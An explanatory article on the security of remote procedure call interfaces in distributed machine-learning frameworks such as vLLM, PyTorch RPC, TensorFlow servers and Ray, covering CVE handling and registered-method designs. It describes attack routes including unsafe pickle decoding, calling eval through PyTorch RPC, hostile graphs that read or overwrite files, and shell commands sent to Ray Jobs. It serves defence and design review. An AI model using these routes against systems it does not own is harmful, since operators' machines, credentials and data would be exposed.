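# Security of Remote Procedure Call Interfaces in Distributed Machine-Learning Frameworks

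## How a remote procedure call works in distributed machine learning

A remote procedure call (RPC) is a request from one process (a running program) to run a function in another process, usually on another machine. Distributed machine-learning frameworks, which spread the training or serving of a model over many processors, depend on these calls. One process or machine, the driver (or head node), coordinates the job. It tells the workers which functions to run, sends them the data and collects the results. In many frameworks, a worker accepts these commands from any process that can reach its network port, so an outsider who reaches the port may also be able to issue commands, alter the job's data or run their own code on the machine.

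### Why one job needs many processes

The largest models are usually split across machines because they do not fit in the memory of one machine's graphics processors (GPUs). A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, must be in the memory of the GPUs that compute with them. *Architecture Overview*, in the documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, gives the example of a model with 405 billion weights that takes up roughly 810 GB. A machine with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB. With two such machines, each of the sixteen GPUs holds about 50 GB of weights and has some 30 GB left for the requests in progress.

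Engineers split a model across GPUs in two ways. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the arithmetic of each layer and combine their partial results. Red Hat's *Distributed inference with vLLM* (2025) explains that this speeds up the answers but requires very fast links between the GPUs. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds several consecutive layers and passes its output to the next machine. For a model too large for one machine, vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* recommends tensor parallelism inside each machine and pipeline parallelism between machines. For the two machines here, that means splitting each layer into eight shares and the model into two pipeline stages.

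This creates a lot of traffic between programs. For this model, vLLM runs eighteen processes: one worker per GPU, an engine core that acts as the driver and decides which requests advance at each step, and an API server that receives users' requests.

Training jobs are split for the same reason, and also so that many workers can process different parts of the data at once. Some training methods add more traffic. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the scores its own answers receive, the training processes must keep sending new weights to the processes that generate the answers. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.weight_update.llm.vllm_nccl*, a component of a reinforcement-learning library, does this in two layers. It uses an RPC to tell the workers to prepare for new weights, then moves the weights over a separate channel built for bulk data. It is common to separate the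 short command from the data transfer in this way, and the transfer may be hundreds of gigabytes.

### The interfaces a job opens

The public interface is the port that receives end users' requests. In vLLM, it is a web server that accepts prompts and returns text. It can also produce embeddings (numerical representations of text) or transcribe audio.

Operators need a control interface to run the service. vLLM's *Security* documentation lists web paths that pause generation, abort requests, rescale the job or replace the model's weights. These paths are on the same web server as the users' paths, so a single open port can carry both kinds of request. Operators can also enable a separate port for gRPC, a general-purpose RPC system, and use it to stop the engine entirely. When a model spans several machines, vLLM by default uses Ray, a framework for running Python programs across a cluster.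 Ray's control interfaces are broader, and developers use them to submit whole programs through Ray Jobs and work interactively through Ray Client. According to Ray's *Security* documentation, both give complete access to the cluster and its computing resources.

The job's processes also exchange messages with one another. The driver sends commands to workers, GPUs exchange partial results, and machines share cached intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. Finally, the processes use a shared store to find one another. A process that has just started does not know its peers' addresses, so each process writes its own details to the store, at an agreed location, and reads the others' details there. PyTorch, the library on which much machine-learning software is built, provides such a store, called TCPStore.

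Control ports, worker messages and the store are internal interfaces that only the job's own processes and operators should call. The network itself does not distinguish them from other interfaces. The vLLM documentation describes all communication between a job's machines as insecure by default and in need of protection by an isolated network.

### One call in five steps

Suppose a user sends a question to the two-machine service. The API server passes it to the engine core, which schedules it with other requests and then calls all sixteen workers to run the computation. The call has five steps: connection, decoding, dispatch, execution and reply.

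*Step 1, connection.* In vLLM's source code, the message queue sets up the channel when the job starts. The driver opens a port on its own network address with the messaging library ZeroMQ. The eight workers on the driver's machine read its messages from shared memory, while the eight on the other machine connect to the port. Once every worker has subscribed, the driver sends a message that it is ready. With no check on who subscribes, an attacker who connects to the driver can listen to the broadcast commands, but has to pose as the driver or take control of it to send any. In other frameworks, the worker listens and the caller connects, so an ordinary connection is enough to send a command. According to PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, the library's distributed features accept connections from anywhere and execute the work they receive without any checks.

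*Step 2, decoding.* A network carries only bytes, so the driver turns the command into bytes (serialization) and the worker rebuilds it on arrival (decoding, also called deserialization). vLLM's queue uses pickle, Python's built-in serialization format. Decoding it can call functions chosen by whoever sent the message, even a stranger. Even when a format runs no code, the sender can influence how much memory the machine uses. For example, vLLM lets users submit embeddings in a compressed form that includes their dimensions, and without a limit a message of a few hundred bytes could expand into hundreds of gigabytes. The server checks the declared size before it allocates memory, with a default limit of 2 GiB.

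If the method's name is inside the encoded message, as it is in vLLM, the worker must decode the whole message before it can identify the requested function. Checking the name therefore cannot prevent harm done during decoding.

In step 3, *dispatch*, the worker picks the function to run. In an earlier release of vLLM's *multiproc executor*, the component that sends the calls, each message contains a method, its arguments, and the number of the worker that should answer (or no number, if all should). For an ordinary step of text generation, vLLM's driver sends the method name "execute_model". The same code also accepts a function in place of a name, serializes it, and sends it to the workers. An attacker who can send functions can supply any program, whereas one who can send only names is limited to the functions the worker already has. Some frameworks restrict clients further, to registered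 methods, which are functions that the server has published under fixed names.

*Step 4, execution.* The worker runs the chosen function on the arguments. For "execute_model", the arguments are the scheduler's decisions about which requests to advance. A stranger who can call only legitimate functions still chooses their arguments, and a bad argument can do damage, for example by loading the wrong weights or generating so much text that nobody else gets an answer. End users have a little of this power even through the public interface. One parameter of a vLLM request sets how many alternative answers the model writes. The server rejects values above 16,384 by default, and vLLM suggests lowering this limit to something like 64 or 128 for a public service.

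Code that runs in this step has the rights of the account that started the worker. It can use the GPUs and read any file the account can read, and it may find credentials. When vLLM runs across several machines with Ray, the driver by default copies nearly all its environment variables (settings that a process inherits when it starts) to the workers. These variables can include access tokens for model repositories or cloud storage.

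In the fifth step, the worker sends back its result. Unless a time limit expires first, the driver collects the result and the API server turns it into text for the user. An unauthorized caller receives whatever the function returns, which may be private data or configuration details. An attacker who has taken a worker's place can return false results, or return nothing and stall the job until the time limit expires. The driver also has to decode the reply, so it faces the same decoding risk from its workers that they face from incoming calls.

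### Binding, trust boundaries and the three checks

Binding is the choice of network addresses on which a server accepts connections. A server may bind to the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach, to one network card, or to all interfaces, meaning every network the machine is attached to. In a thread on the vLLM forum, *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*, a user started a very small model on one computer and found fifteen open sockets, the endpoints on which programs listen. Thirteen were on loopback. The other two were on all interfaces: the web server, as expected, and a port belonging to the engine core. An answer in the thread said the extra sockets were not open to outside access, but according to the listing, the engine core's port was, unless a firewall blocked it. Another participant traced that port to PyTorch's distributed set-up. This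 fits vLLM's account that PyTorch's TCPStore listens on all interfaces by default, even when the whole job runs on one machine.

A trust boundary encloses the processes that a system's design assumes are friendly. The boundary itself provides no protection. In vLLM, it encloses the entire Ray cluster. Anyone who can run code in the cluster is trusted as much as the driver, so vLLM does not try to hide the driver's credentials from the workers. The frameworks generally assume that the network around the job is trusted too.

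Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. Encryption prevents anyone on the path between two machines from reading a message, and its usual forms also let the receiver detect changes made in transit.

A server can have any one of these protections without the others, though people often discuss them together. Suppose a worker listens for commands on one port.

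- If it binds to loopback and does nothing else, no outsider can connect. Any other program on the machine can still give it orders.
- If it listens on the network and encrypts its traffic, an eavesdropper learns nothing. A stranger who connects directly gets an encrypted channel too, and the worker runs the stranger's command.
- If it demands a secret token but does not encrypt, a stranger without the token fails. Somebody who can watch the traffic copies the token and succeeds.
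- If it lets every caller ask for its status and refuses every request to shut down, it has a simple form of authorization with no authentication. Since it cannot tell callers apart, it has to refuse the operator as well.

Ray, for example, has only some of these protections. It can encrypt its gRPC traffic with TLS, the web's standard encryption protocol, and version 2.52.0 added built-in token authentication. But Ray has no access controls between developers who share a cluster, so anyone with a valid token can do whatever any other developer can do. Ray's documentation presents both features as additions to an isolated network, not substitutes for one.

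### How flaws are reported, numbered and scored

Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's supplier, which prepares a fix and publishes an advisory describing the flaw and listing the affected and repaired versions. A number from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Nearly 500 organisations may assign these numbers, including many suppliers that number flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the organisation whose remit best fits the product the first opportunity to assign a number. If that organisation declines to number a publicly disclosed flaw, or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, have another organisation assign the number. MITRE,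 a US non-profit that serves as an assigner of last resort, also takes requests from finders whose supplier is uncooperative or cannot be reached.

The CVE rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit security policy. Assigners should count insecure default settings, but may exempt defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. This leaves wide room for judgment, as the rules state. A CVE number also proves less than many readers suppose. Minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, describe the system as "attestation based", meaning that it relies on what the assigner declares. They also record worry about a rising volume of weak or unconfirmed reports.

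The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. For versions 3 and 4, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 high and scores of 9.0 or above critical. Advisories normally print the base score. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, which owns the standard, warns that this score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The security company Rapid7 (2023) adds that only the organisation using the software can supply the figures for its own environment. A vulnerability in a service on an internal port therefore has the same base score on a sealed network as on the open internet, though the danger is very different.

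Anyone may dispute a CVE number. According to MITRE, disputes arise more often after publication than before it, for instance because a supplier had no process for handling reports. A disputed record stays public with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. The tag can remain indefinitely, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the programme's podcast, We Speak CVE. To withdraw a record, the assigner changes its state to "rejected" and gives a reason, such as a duplicate or a finding that no vulnerability exists. Both disputes and withdrawals are rare for published records. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted 40,480 records for 2025, of which 120 carried the disputed tag in early January 2026. Assigners had rejected 85 after publication and another 18 after a dispute, and had dropped 1,545 numbers before publishing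 anything.

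## Interfaces built to run the code they are sent

Some behaviour that people report as a vulnerability is an intentional feature of the framework. TensorFlow's server for distributed training, PyTorch's RPC package and Ray's cluster interfaces all exist so that one machine can give another new work, including work written after the receiving machine started. TensorFlow's server receives a graph of operations, PyTorch's package receives a reference to a Python function, and Ray accepts a function's code or a shell command.

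### TensorFlow: computation graphs

TensorFlow, a machine-learning library from Google, can represent a calculation as a computation graph. Each node is an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and the edges carry tensors (arrays, usually of numbers but sometimes of text) from one operation to the next. A researcher builds the graph in Python on one machine. Another machine can then run it without the researcher's Python code, because the operations are compiled into TensorFlow.

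tf.train.Server, now called tf.distribute.Server, accepts these graphs over a network. According to TensorFlow's *tf.distribute.Server* documentation, each server represents a set of devices, such as GPUs, and can communicate with every other server in its cluster. A client opens a session on one of the servers, sends a graph and receives the results.

TensorFlow's security guide describes the server in almost the same terms that PyTorch uses for its distributed features. The server has no authorization protocol, sends messages unencrypted, accepts connections from anywhere and executes graphs without checking them. The guide concludes that anyone with network access to the server can run arbitrary code with the privileges of the user who started it.

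That conclusion may seem too strong for a server that receives only graphs. TensorFlow stores a graph as a protocol buffer, a structured format, and decoding it runs no code. Each node must name an operation that the server already has, so a sender cannot add a new operation by putting it in a graph. On this view, a graph is data, like a spreadsheet full of formulas, and the server only does the arithmetic.

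TensorFlow has one operation that reads a file into a tensor and another that writes a tensor's contents to a file. Ordinary programs need both, to load training examples and to save results. If a stranger sends a graph that uses the reading operation with a path of their choice, the server returns the file's contents to them. With the writing operation, the stranger can replace any file the server's account can change. If the machine later runs that file, for instance as a start-up script or as part of the researcher's own program, it runs the stranger's code.

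This last step depends on the account's permissions and on what the machine runs afterwards. On a tightly restricted account, a hostile graph might only be able to read and damage data. For security purposes, a message that opens and overwrites files on the receiver's machine is still a program. TensorFlow's developers go further and tell users to assume that a process that loads an untrusted graph "effectively executes arbitrary code".

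The same guide, however, considers PNG, BMP and GIF images, WAV audio and CSV tables safe to accept from strangers, because of the security history of the libraries that read them. The danger of a checkpoint, the file of weights saved during training, depends on the graph that uses it. The checkpoint's values are only data, but a graph may use one of them to build a file path, and whoever wrote the checkpoint then chooses which file the graph touches.

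A server that inspected each graph and refused file operations would remove the most direct route of attack, but TensorFlow's developers say there is currently no good way to detect a malicious graph. They also treat memory corruption in a faulty operation as a security issue only when a production-grade, benign model can trigger it. A filter that allowed only arithmetic operations may therefore still be unsafe, because a hostile graph could supply strange inputs that corrupt memory in ways the developers don't treat as a security issue.

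Treating the sender as trusted also affects decisions elsewhere in TensorFlow. In eager mode, where operations run one at a time as the program calls them, TensorFlow skips some tensor shape checks. The guide rates the security impact of these missing checks as low, on the grounds that an attacker who controls the model can run code anyway. When several customers share a service, any customer who supplies a graph can run code inside that service, and the guide leaves it to the operator to isolate customers from one another.

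### PyTorch: functions sent by reference

PyTorch's torch.distributed.rpc package lets one process run a function in another. The caller can wait for the result, collect it later, or leave it on the other machine and keep a reference. PyTorch's *Distributed RPC Framework* (2019) illustrates the last option with a parameter server, a process that holds weights shared by several training processes. The driver tells the parameter server to create a large table of weights and passes the reference to a trainer, without ever handling the table. Any process that initializes the package can both send and receive calls, so the driver can be sent functions to run, just as the workers can.

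Suppose a trainer needs the parameter server to run `update_table`, a function a researcher has written in `training.py`. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.rpc.api* contains the client's half of the call, and PyTorch's *internal.py* (version 2.6.0) contains the code for packing and unpacking.

1. The trainer's copy of the library confirms that update_table is something Python can call. It then checks whether the function is one of PyTorch's built-in operators, such as tensor addition, or a function compiled with TorchScript, a restricted form of Python. It is neither.
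2. The library puts the function and its arguments into an object called PythonUDF (UDF stands for "user-defined function"). The object has three fields: the function, its positional arguments and its keyword arguments.
3. Pickle turns this object into bytes. The library puts any tensors in a separate table and leaves only their positions in the pickled bytes, so the large arrays do not go through pickle. For the function, pickle writes the module's name and the function's name, "training" and "update_table". It does not copy the code.
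4. The parameter server gives the bytes to Python's ordinary unpickler, which imports the module, finds the function and rebuilds the PythonUDF. If the module has no such function, the caller receives an error explaining that both sides must define it.
5. A short routine named _run_function calls the function on the arguments, and the result goes back to the trainer. If the call fails, the reply contains the type of error, the worker's identifying details and a traceback, which is a list of the lines of code that led to the failure.

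None of these steps compares the function with a list of permitted functions. The receiver checks only whether the function exists. The risk from decoding pickle arises earlier, at step 4.

A caller who sends a function by reference can name only functions the receiving machine already has, but these include functions in Python's standard library that start other programs, delete files and open network connections. They also include Python's built-in eval, which evaluates text as a Python expression. A caller who names eval and supplies the text as its argument is still sending code, and does not need to know anything about the researcher's program.

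Arghire's *Critical PyTorch Vulnerability Can Lead to Sensitive AI Data Theft* reports that Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in machine-learning software, used eval as its example when explaining CVE-2024-5480. Whether this counts as a flaw is disputed, and GitLab's entry for a later report about PythonUDF, *CVE-2024-7804* (2025), has been withdrawn as known functionality. PyTorch's documentation shows that callers may send functions they did not write. One of its examples runs Python's built-in min, which returns the smallest of several values, on another worker.

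The package also lets a caller who holds a reference to an object on another worker call one of the object's methods by giving only the method's name. PyTorch's documentation describes this as equivalent to sending a small helper function that looks up the method and calls it. This narrower kind of call is a convenience for the programmer, and the worker still accepts any function.

RemoteModule is a similar case. It creates part of a neural network on another worker, so that one process can use a layer that sits in another's memory. The caller sends a class and the arguments for building an object from it. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.nn.api.remote_module*, the receiving worker first calls whatever it was sent and then checks that the result is a neural-network module. If it is not, the worker raises an error, but by then the call has already happened. The check helps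 a programmer who passed the wrong class by mistake. It does not stop someone who passed a harmful function on purpose. (Debian's security tracker, in its entry *CVE-2024-48063*, calls a report about RemoteModule a non-issue, since PyTorch documents the feature for internal communication only.)

PyTorch also uses the package internally. In an ordinary shutdown, the processes wait for one another by sending functions. Each sends one to a leader to report that it has reached the shutdown, and the leader then sends one that releases the others. An allowlist for the package would therefore have to include these internal functions as well as the researcher's own.

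#### Built-in operators take a stricter path

The package handles its built-in operators differently. When the trainer calls PyTorch's own addition function on another worker, the message contains a text description of the operator instead of a Python function. The description gives the operator's name and argument types, and a list of typed values accompanies it. The receiver's code, in PyTorch's *script_call.cpp*, compares the text with the descriptions of the operators registered under that name and refuses the call unless one matches exactly. The package also identifies TorchScript functions by name, and both workers have to define them.

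Here the receiver accepts only registered operators. A caller cannot reach eval by this path, because eval is not registered and the receiver imports nothing to look for it. The comparison limits callers, although the developers seem to have written it to pick the right version of an operator when several share a name. A comment in the code calls the method a temporary solution.

However, the sender chooses which path a message takes. A worker that strictly matches operators also accepts PythonUDF messages, so an attacker can send one of those instead. Strict matching would protect a worker only if the worker refused PythonUDF messages, and then researchers could no longer run ordinary Python functions on it.

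#### How far PyTorch still maintains the package

PyTorch's documentation, last updated on 14 May 2026, describes the RPC package as "stable and in maintenance mode", which normally means that developers fix faults but add no features. GPU support is still in beta, and several features, including remote references and RemoteModule, do not support tensors in Nvidia GPU memory. That rules out much of today's distributed training.

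Most PyTorch users rarely use the RPC package. Maitra (2026) writes in *PyTorch distributed is changing and TorchComms is why* that for most of them "distributed" still means c10d, the layer through which processes exchange and combine partial results. But the RPC package remains part of PyTorch, and jobs that depend on it, such as those built around parameter servers, can still run. Maintenance mode makes a redesign of the call path unlikely, but a security fix is still possible. Anyone who still runs such a job should expect its workers to accept any function for as long as the job exists.

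### Ray: functions, actors and shell commands

In Ray, a developer marks a function in an ordinary Python program as remote, and each call to it becomes a task. Ray finds a worker process with enough free resources, runs the function there and gives the caller a reference to the result. If the developer marks a class instead, Ray creates an actor, which is a worker process that holds one object of that class and runs its methods on request. An actor keeps its state between calls, so it can load a model once and then answer thousands of requests, whereas separate tasks might each have to load the model again.

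Ray sends functions with cloudpickle, a library that extends pickle. Pickle writes only a function's name, but cloudpickle also writes the code of functions defined in the main script or an interactive notebook. Functions from installed libraries are still sent by name. A developer can therefore write a function on a laptop and run it on a hundred machines without copying the program to them. The same call would fail in PyTorch's RPC package because the receiving machines would lack the function's definition. This difference matters little to an attacker, since a PyTorch caller has nearly the same freedom through eval.

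The Jobs interface is even simpler and lets someone outside the cluster submit a whole program by an ordinary web request. Ray's *submit_job* defines a job's entry point as "The shell command to run for this job". A typical command starts a Python script, which then creates tasks and actors across the cluster, but the interface accepts any command. An error message quoted in Ray's guide to the command-line tool indicates that the standard Unix shell, /bin/sh, runs the command.

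A job's other settings let the submitter name a working directory, list Python packages for Ray to install before the job starts, and reserve processors, GPUs and memory for the command. The reservations help Ray decide where to run the job, but they do not restrict what the command does. By default, Ray reserves no processors or GPUs for the command, since most of the computing happens in the tasks that the command launches.

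Ray's Jobs interface is designed to run a caller's command in the shell, without any serialization format or lookup of function names. Improvements to the other interfaces therefore do not make this one safer. If Ray's developers replaced cloudpickle everywhere with a format that cannot run code, a stranger who reached the Jobs interface could still submit a command.

Ray's documentation lists three ways in which a person with access to these ports can run code: explicitly, by submitting a job or using Ray Client; indirectly, through the web interface of Ray's dashboard; and implicitly, through cloudpickle. It adds that Ray does not distinguish between submitted code that is "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". (A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence, and S3 is Amazon's file storage.)

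### The three designs compared

The table lists PyTorch's two paths and Ray's two interfaces separately because their receivers check different things. The code runs with the privileges of an operating-system account unless the operator has added a container or some other restriction.

| Interface | What the caller sends | What the receiver checks first | Whose privileges the work has |
|---|---|---|---|
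| TensorFlow server | A graph of operations, with input values | That it has the operations; not who sent the graph or what the graph does | The user who started the server |
| PyTorch RPC, Python function | The name of any importable function, with arguments of any type | That the function exists | The user who started the PyTorch process |
| PyTorch RPC, built-in operator | An operator's name and argument types, with typed values | That the description matches a registered operator | The same user, but only for that operator |
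| Ray tasks and actors | A function or class, often including its code, with arguments | A token, if the operator has enabled one; nothing about the function | The account that runs Ray's worker processes |
| Ray Jobs | A shell command, with packages to install | A token, if the operator has enabled one; nothing about the command | The account that runs Ray on the machine |

Most of these checks are for correctness, catching errors such as a misspelled function or a nonexistent operator, and would not stop a competent attacker. Only Ray's token concerns the caller's identity, and it does not limit what the caller may run.

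The privileges of the account that runs a job matter as much as the checks on the job's interface. If a researcher starts a PyTorch job from a personal account that holds their source code, unpublished results and keys to cloud storage, a stranger who can call a function in that job can read all of these, though the job needs only the training data. If the researcher instead uses an account that can do nothing but read the training data and write to a single output folder, the interface accepts the same calls, but the stranger can reach only those places.

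### What researchers gain from the flexibility

Researchers change their programs often. If workers accepted only a fixed set of functions, trying each new idea would mean editing the worker's code, copying it to every machine and restarting the job, which may take a long time if the model has to be reloaded. In Ray, the researcher just edits a function and calls it. TensorFlow's server receives each new model as a graph, so the server itself doesn't need to change.

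Remote functions also suit jobs in which processes do different things at different times. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, for example, each of several processes fetches the latest version of a model, runs it in a simulated environment, computes how the weights should change and sends the changes back. Collective operations, which exchange data among a group of processes and require every member to take part, fit this pattern badly because some simulations finish sooner than others. With remote calls, each process can contact the one that holds the model whenever it is ready, and developers do not have to design a new network protocol for each training method.

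Ray's Jobs interface helps people share machines. Each job lists its own packages, so two experiments that need different versions of a library can run on one cluster. The submitter can run one command on a laptop to start a program that uses all the machines, without logging in to any of them.

The interface can provide these benefits without being open to strangers. A researcher who is already allowed to run programs on a cluster gains speed from Ray or PyTorch's RPC package, but no new rights. The risk comes from people who can reach the port but have no right to run programs on the machine. Colleagues who share a cluster are a less clear case, because they may all be allowed to use the machines but not to read one another's data. Ray does not try to isolate jobs from one another, and its documentation recommends separate clusters for jobs that need isolation.

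Flexibility is also much less useful in production. A service that answers users' questions runs the same few functions throughout its life. In vLLM, being able to send a function instead of a method name mainly helps developers who extend the system, for instance to load new weights during reinforcement learning.

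## Method names registered on the server

A server that accepts only registered methods lets callers run only the functions it has published by name. If all of those functions are harmless, a stranger who reaches the port can do little harm.

### Registration in TensorFlow

TensorFlow has an interface that works this way, `tf.distribute.experimental.rpc.Server`, which is separate from its server that accepts whole graphs. It has three documented operations. A developer calls `create` with a communication layer (only gRPC works) and an address, `register` once for each function, and then `start` to begin listening for requests.

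`register` takes the method name that clients will use and the function to run. The function must be a `tf.function` (a Python function that TensorFlow turns into a computation graph) or a version of one already fixed to particular input types. The method name need not match the function's name in the code. In the documentation's example, the developer registers a function called `remote_fn`, which adds two numbers, as "addition".

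The example also gives the function an input signature, which declares the number, types and shapes of its arguments. Here there are two, each a single 32-bit integer.

Clients can make only two kinds of request, Call and List. Both appear in the Go code on pkg.go.dev that was generated from TensorFlow's definition of the service. Call runs a registered method. Its request has two fields, a method name and a list of tensors, and its reply is another list of tensors. List takes an empty request and returns the name of every registered method, with a description of its inputs and outputs.

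Neither request adds a function. `register` belongs to the server object inside the server's own process, so a remote client cannot call it.

A client normally uses List as soon as it connects. According to TensorFlow's *tf.distribute.experimental.rpc.Client*, a client created in eager mode requests the server's registered methods and adds them to itself. A program connected to the example server can then call `client.addition(a, b)`. It can also pass the name "addition" to the general `call` method. Both return immediately with an object that will later hold the result or an error, while `addition_blocking` waits for the result. A client created inside a `tf.function` does not get these extra methods and has to use `call`.

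TensorFlow's developers still label the interface experimental, and TensorFlow's README for it warns that the code may move to a separate repository.

### The "addition" call in five steps

The example server listens only on the loopback address. If the developer chose a network address so that other machines could connect, anyone who could reach the port could try a call. `create` takes only the communication layer and the address, so it has no argument for a password or token. The client connects, sends List, and receives a list with one method, which takes two integers and returns one.

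When the program requests the sum of 2 and 3, the client packs the text "addition" and two tensors into a protocol buffer, whose format has no field for a function. The server unpacks the buffer into text and numbers.

To dispatch the call, the server looks for "addition" among its registered names and finds `remote_fn`. If the client had sent "eval", the server would have found nothing to run, although Python's `eval` exists in the process that created the server. PyTorch's RPC package would have imported `eval` and called it.

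The server runs a graph with a single addition in it. The caller chose the two numbers but cannot add an operation that reads a file. They can still choose numbers whose sum is too large for a 32-bit integer. The largest such integer is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it normally gives a large negative number. That does no damage here, but it might if another part of the program used the sum as a size or an array index.

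The server returns one tensor containing 5. The client can check whether the call succeeded and read either the value or TensorFlow's error code and message. It can also set a time limit, but this only limits how long the client waits. A stranger can omit the limit and send as many additions as the server can handle.

### Four ways to choose a function

The dispatch step differs a great deal between frameworks, and it largely determines what a caller can run.

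| What the client sends | Interfaces that work this way | What the caller can run |
|---|---|---|
| A function, including its code | Ray's tasks and actors | Any program |
| The name of any importable function | PyTorch's RPC package, for Python functions | Anything installed on the receiving machine, including `eval` |
| The name of any attribute of a server object | vLLM's `collective_rpc` | Any method that the object has |
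| The name of an entry in a closed table | TensorFlow's "addition" server, ordinary gRPC services, PyTorch's built-in operators | The functions in the table |

PyTorch's developers deliberately let callers name any importable function. In the PyTorch forum thread *About distributed autograd and optimizer*, someone who appears to be one of the developers explains that all workers are peers, that each runs its own server in the background, and that any worker can send any other a function to run. The same person adds that the developers did not plan to change this in the foreseeable future.

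Attribute lookup and a closed table are easy to confuse because in both cases the client sends a short name. TensorFlow's table contains only names that a developer registered, whereas attribute lookup lets the client call any method the object has, including methods meant only for other parts of the same program and methods inherited from parent classes. Python programmers mark private methods with a leading underscore, but `getattr`, the function that does the lookup, ignores this convention. So a developer who adds a helper method to a worker for internal use also exposes it to remote clients, perhaps without noticing.

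Attribute lookup still exposes much less than importing by name, because a caller cannot reach `eval` unless the object has a method that leads to it. The danger depends on which methods the object has, and the developers may not have reviewed them with untrusted callers in mind.

A server can make attribute lookup safer by checking the result before using it. vLLM's decoder does this for tensors. Each tensor arrives with the name of its number type, such as "float32", which the decoder looks up in PyTorch's main module. That module also contains many functions, so the decoder uses an `assert` statement to confirm that the result is a number type, and stops if it is not. Python skips `assert` statements in optimized mode, so an ordinary `if` check would be more robust.

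#### gRPC services

An ordinary gRPC service has a table of methods that is fixed from the start. The developer writes a definition that lists each method with its request and reply types, and a generator turns the definition into server and client code. In the Go code for TensorFlow's service, the table has two entries, Call and List, each with its own handler.

The generated code also contains a placeholder that every server must include. If developers later add a method to the definition, an existing server can still compile without implementing it, and the placeholder answers calls to that method with an error. With attribute lookup, by contrast, a new method is callable as soon as it exists.

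#### Two approaches to weight updates

Weight updates in reinforcement learning illustrate the tradeoffs of each design. SGLang, another open-source program for serving language models, can load new weights from disk, take them from tensors in memory, or receive them through a communication group shared with the training processes. Each option has its own interface with a defined request format.

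Ray's library for serving language models includes a general method for the same purpose, also called `collective_rpc`. The trainer passes the name of a worker method as a string, along with its arguments, and receives a list with one result from each worker. This lets a researcher add a fourth way of moving weights to the worker and call it immediately. SGLang's approach needs a new interface for each new way of moving weights, but a reviewer knows which requests to examine.

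### vLLM's collective_rpc

In vLLM, `collective_rpc` makes every worker run the same method. Developers can call it from Python, and in development mode vLLM's web server also exposes it at `/collective_rpc`.

In vLLM 0.14.0, the server reads a request to the web path as JSON and returns an error if the JSON is invalid or the method name is missing. Otherwise it passes the name, the arguments and an optional time limit to the engine, which calls the workers. It does not check the name against a list of allowed methods.

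The name can then go to a routine called `run_method`. If the method arrives as text, the routine looks it up on the object with `getattr`. It rebuilds a function from bytes with cloudpickle, and it calls a function directly. JSON cannot represent raw bytes or a function, so a caller who has only the web path gets attribute lookup. Python code has more options through vLLM's class for offline use, which generates text without a web server. That class has both `collective_rpc` and `apply_model`, which runs the developer's own function on the model inside each worker.

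The web path also restricts arguments, but only weakly. According to a comment in the code, callers may pass only text, for security, and a method that needs richer data must decode the text itself. Type hints mark the arguments as text, but Python does not enforce type hints and the code never checks the arguments, so a request can contain numbers or nested lists. Enforcing the rule would not remove the risk, because text can hold an encoded object, and if the worker method decodes that object with pickle, the sender can run code. Whoever writes each method is therefore responsible for decoding the text safely.

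Once the workers finish, the server returns lists and dictionaries unchanged and converts most other results to text. A caller can therefore read information as well as give commands.

vLLM's developers describe the path as "extremely dangerous" and tell operators never to enable development mode in production. The warning may seem excessive for a path that can run only methods the workers already have. But those methods include the ones that operate the model, and plugins (separately installed packages that extend vLLM) can add others. The set of reachable methods therefore varies between installations, and a developer who judged it safe on one could be wrong about another.

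vLLM's main protection is that the path does not exist unless the operator has enabled development mode. This is stronger than it would be to accept every request and then filter some out, since no request can exploit a mistake in code that the server has not attached. Once the path exists, filtering by web address is too coarse to help much. The method's name is in the body of the request, so a filter that looks only at paths must allow every method or none.

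Developers can, however, give users access to an open dispatcher through an endpoint that fixes the method name. The example in vLLM's *Endpoint Plugins* adds a web path whose code calls `collective_rpc` with the name "get_scheduler_config". Users of that path can request the scheduler's settings but cannot change the name or supply arguments, so for them the interface is as restrictive as TensorFlow's "addition" server, although `collective_rpc` itself would accept any name. An operator can allow the people who need the new path to use it and leave `/collective_rpc` switched off.

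### When a closed table limits the caller

The argument for registered methods is that a caller can do only what the listed functions do, so a developer can secure the interface by listing safe functions. This depends on four conditions:

1. The table is really closed, so that no entry leads to functions outside it.
2. The server checks the arguments as well as the name.
3. Every listed function is safe for every caller who can reach the server.
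4. Only trusted code can add a name or replace the function behind it.

The "addition" server comes close to meeting all four. Larger systems often fail at least one.

#### Entries that lead outside the table

The gRPC table for TensorFlow's RPC service lists two methods, Call and List. Call takes a method name and looks it up in a second table of registered functions. This is safe as long as Call accepts only the names in that table. A similar service could have a Call method that used `getattr` or imported whatever function the client named, and its gRPC table would look the same.

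vLLM in development mode has this problem. Its web paths form a fixed list, but `/collective_rpc` is one of them and opens onto all the workers' methods. Ray Jobs has it too, since one of its web requests carries a shell command. Counting the entries in a table therefore gives little idea of what a caller can do. A reviewer has to check whether any entry uses an argument as the name of something else to run.

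A server can also offer a closed table alongside an open dispatcher, as PyTorch's RPC package does with its built-in operators and PythonUDF messages.

#### Arguments that pass the checks

An input signature restricts an argument's type and shape but not its value. The signature for "addition" excludes text and arrays but accepts any pair of 32-bit integers. Limits on values, such as a maximum size, must be enforced in the function itself or in a check before it. TensorFlow's documentation does not describe how the server handles tensors that do not fit the signature, so a developer who relies on the signature for security should test that case.

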